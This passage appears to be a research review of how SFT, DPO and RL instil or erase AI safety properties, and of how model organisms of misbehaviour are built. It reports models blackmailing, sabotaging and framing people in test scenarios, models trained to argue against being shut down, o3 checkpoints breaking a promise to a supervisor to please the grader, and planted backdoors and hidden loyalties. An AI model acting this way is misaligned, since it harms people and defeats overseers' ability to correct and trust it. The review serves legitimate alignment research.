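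Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average. SFT on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation lowered the rate only to 15%. Training on transcripts generated with added instructions lowered it to about 3%. The assistant avoided the harmful action in both sets, but it explained its values more often in the second. Cutting every dataset to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. The instructions may also have improved the answers in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of explaining values.

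Examples that resemble the test also have a drawback, because they lowered the misalignment rate on the test without improving the model on a broader automated audit. About 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice worked as well on the original test as 85 million tokens of the test-like data, and led to better results on the audit. The quality of the answers was critical. When Claude did not rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of Claude's intended values, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

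Most of these experiments used SFT because it is quicker to repeat. Kutasov and colleagues say that the same prompts had similar effects in RL with suitable rewards, but they give no figures. Their results therefore support including reasons, but not choosing SFT over RL.

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested the same idea on a much simpler behavior. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics solutions with the final answer in a box, then asked it questions unrelated to mathematics.

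| Training examples | Non-mathematical answers in a box |
|---|---|
| Boxed solutions only | 10.3% |
| With a neutral opening sentence | 62.5% |
| With "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}" | 94.5% |
| With that sentence, but no training on the box itself | 97.4% |

The stated rule clearly helped, but a neutral sentence saying that the question was one of a larger set produced much of the same benefit. The researchers have no explanation for this, but perhaps the model learned to open every answer with the fixed sentence, which then prompted the box in any context. Other neutral sentences gave rates from 21.5% to 62.5%, so part of the benefit of a reason may have little to do with its meaning.

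Models trained to show concern for animals or to argue against being shut down did so more strongly when the training answers gave more explicit reasons. The comparison answers still contained ordinary practical reasons, so these experiments compare kinds of reasons. The shutdown result also shows that reasons can make an unwanted trait generalize.

Choosing which model writes the reasons involves a trade-off. Having GPT-4.1 rewrite the answers, instead of the model being trained, produced a stronger trait but a larger loss of accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, mixing in the model's own answers to ordinary prompts from the start recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept the desired behavior. Adding those answers only afterward restored accuracy but weakened the behavior.

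### Making the property last

A safety property can also disappear during routine training. De la Fuente and Conmy examined two Qwen models that other researchers had trained to accept impermanence, aiming to reduce self-interested misbehavior. One was trained with SFT alone, while the other went through *model spec midtraining* before SFT. Anthropic proposed this method, which trains a model on synthetic documents about its specification before training it on examples of the behavior.

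Both models then received harmless SFT on their own kind of answers. At the worst point, the model trained only with SFT had lost 88% of its improvement over the base model, compared with 39% for the model also trained on documents. This is direct evidence that harmless training can undo a safety property. The benefit of training on documents is less certain because there was only one run per model.

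Kutasov and colleagues found that improvements from documents and SFT persisted through later RL. But that RL rewarded harmless behavior, which would tend to support the improvements. A developer who plans to follow safety training with RL on programming should test whether the safety property survives. De la Fuente and Conmy list the effect of this kind of RL as an open question.

### Matching a threat model to its likely origin

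If a researcher suspects that a model learned a behavior from text, imitation learning is the natural way to reproduce it. Kutasov and colleagues think that learning from text explains much of Claude's misbehavior in the blackmail scenario. Claude's safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so when Claude had to act with tools, it may have reverted to behaving like the AIs in fiction. Two findings support this explanation. Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI another name, and it misbehaved less when the base model was trained on stories about well-behaved AIs. It is reasonable to infer, though nobody has tested it, that training on stories about badly behaved AIs would model this threat better than RL that rewards blackmail.

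RL is the better match for a behavior that a model learns because the behavior earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies *reward-seeking*, in which a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

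The researchers separated the two by changing the models' beliefs. They trained two copies of a checkpoint on synthetic documents. In one set, the grader prefers a coding style $f$ and another party, such as users, prefers the alternative. The other set reverses these preferences. The documents describe only what each party likes and never how models behave, so the copies have no behavior to imitate. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the two copies use style $f$, the measure is

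$$\Delta_f = \mathrm{logit}\,R_1 - \mathrm{logit}\,R_2, \qquad \mathrm{logit}\,R = \log\frac{R}{1-R}$$

Rates of 80% and 30%, for example, give a gap of 2.2 in the grader's favor.

They applied this to four checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Their choices between parties other than the grader changed much less.

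The next experiment used documents about honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and breaking the promise would let it finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

This is direct evidence that one large RL run made a model more responsive to what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers considered other explanations, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, and found none that accounted for the trend. But no version of o3 received equivalent further training by SFT, so the study can't show that only RL has this effect.

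The effect also may not appear in every RL run. In a course project, vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RL and did not find the effect. The variety of RL tasks might explain the difference, since Højmark and colleagues argue that tracking the grader's preferences is a general strategy that scores well across many environments. Researchers modeling this threat should therefore probably use many kinds of RL task, although this is an inference. They could test it with the framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

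### When SFT can stand in for RL

SFT is often the practical choice even for a threat that would arise through RL. It costs less, it can plant a behavior that the model never shows on its own, and the researcher knows what the model has learned. Højmark and colleagues needed models with known goals to check their method. They instructed copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. They kept the transcripts in which the model did so, removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning as if the goal were its own, and ran SFT on the result. The method identified the planted loyalty in most tests, though less reliably for the model trained to please users.

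Højmark and colleagues caution that these models probably learned surface patterns rather than deep preferences, because they trained on relatively little data. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that simple classifiers can detect some planted backdoors and that ordinary training can make smaller models forget them. It proposes studying how to remove ingrained behaviors that models already have and that share the structure of *scheming*, in which a model hides its aims from its developers. Some model organisms also reveal how researchers made them. Arcadia Alignment describes one that brought up the fictional AI system from its training documents when asked only to imagine a world.

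A behavioral test alone may not distinguish a stand-in from the kind of model it is meant to represent. Besides the SFT-trained models, Højmark and colleagues tested a gpt-oss-120b model that Redwood Research had trained with RL on programming tasks where it could cheat. On short Python problems, they reversed the documents' account of what the grader and users preferred. This changed coding style by 81 percentage points in the SFT model trained to please the grader and by 83 in the RL model. Because the two models started from the same weights and scored almost identically, comparing their internals would be informative, but the paper doesn't do this.

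Two measures can make an SFT stand-in more credible, but neither replaces that comparison. *Three types of model organism* recommends building the same behavior through several independent training pipelines, since a result that holds across all of them is more likely to hold for a real model. *How to train your model organism* suggests averaging the trained weights with the original ones:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

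Setting $q$ below 1 preserves more of the model's original abilities but loses some of the planted behavior. This makes sense for a small quirk in an otherwise normal model. It is less suitable for a threat that develops over a long RL run, because the real model might also have changed a lot during that run.

### An experiment with six training routes

An experiment could test directly whether SFT can stand in for other methods. Researchers would plant one behavior in copies of the same model by six routes:

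- SFT on another model's answers
- SFT on the starting model's own answers
- DPO on another model's pairs
- DPO on the starting model's own pairs
- online RL
- SFT on answers from the RL-trained model

With three random seeds per route, this takes 18 runs. Szablewski and colleagues trained far more models than that at the one-billion-parameter scale, so 18 runs should be manageable.

The behavior might be recommending the train when a user asks about travel. It should already appear in about 10% of the starting model's answers, so that RL has something to reinforce and researchers can collect examples from the model itself. A target rate of about 60% would leave room for differences in either direction. If researchers test each model on 2,000 prompts, the difference between two models' rates has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to match them within a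 few points.

All methods should use the same prompts, and SFT should train on the preferred answers from the DPO data. SFT should also use about as many distinct answers as RL does, because Hou and colleagues found that this number affects generalization. One classifier can both select the training answers and provide the RL reward, but a different one should measure the final rates in case the RL model learns to exploit the first. Training all the weights in 32-bit precision would avoid the distortions from LoRA and coarse rounding described earlier.

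Learning rates are harder to match. Researchers could use the same learning rate for SFT and DPO, save checkpoints often, and choose those closest to the target rate. If RL needs a lower learning rate, an extra SFT run at that learning rate would show how much the difference matters.

Each seed should also use a newly generated dataset, since Szablewski and colleagues found that changing how they generated the data could alter which method left the clearest trace. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* replicated the *Sleeper Agents* experiments and found that whether training removed a backdoor depended on the optimizer, the model and whether the training answers included written reasoning.

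Researchers would then compare the models' activations, the components that cause the behavior, forgetting, and how well the behavior survives the same further training. The 18 models form 153 pairs, of which 18 share a training route and 135 do not. The route matters only if models from different routes differ more than models from the same route.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| SFT and DPO differ, whoever wrote the answers | The loss changes the internal structure |
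| Models group by who wrote the answers, whatever the loss | The data source matters more than the loss |
| SFT and DPO differ only on another model's answers | The effect of the loss depends on the data |
| RL differs from SFT on the starting model's answers but resembles SFT on the RL model's answers | The answers that RL finds matter more than the way it updates the model |
| RL differs from every other route | Sampling new answers throughout training, or penalizing bad ones, has its own effect |
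| Routes differ no more than seeds do | The experiment found no effect of the method |

Three seeds per route are enough to detect only large differences. Even if two routes have the same effect, there is a one-in-ten chance that all three models from one will score above all three from the other. Comparing all six SFT models from the first two routes with all six DPO models would give a stronger test of the loss's effect.

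If SFT on the RL model's answers reproduced RL's internal structure, that would directly support using SFT models as stand-ins for a threat learned from reward. Researchers would still need one RL-trained model to write the answers. They should also repeat the SFT with answers from an RL-trained model of another family, to rule out traits passed on through hidden signals.

Even a clear result would apply only to training that makes an existing behavior more frequent. To study a behavior that the starting model never shows, researchers would first have to train every copy briefly with SFT. All six routes would then start from whatever structure that SFT had created, which could hide some of the differences the experiment is meant to find.
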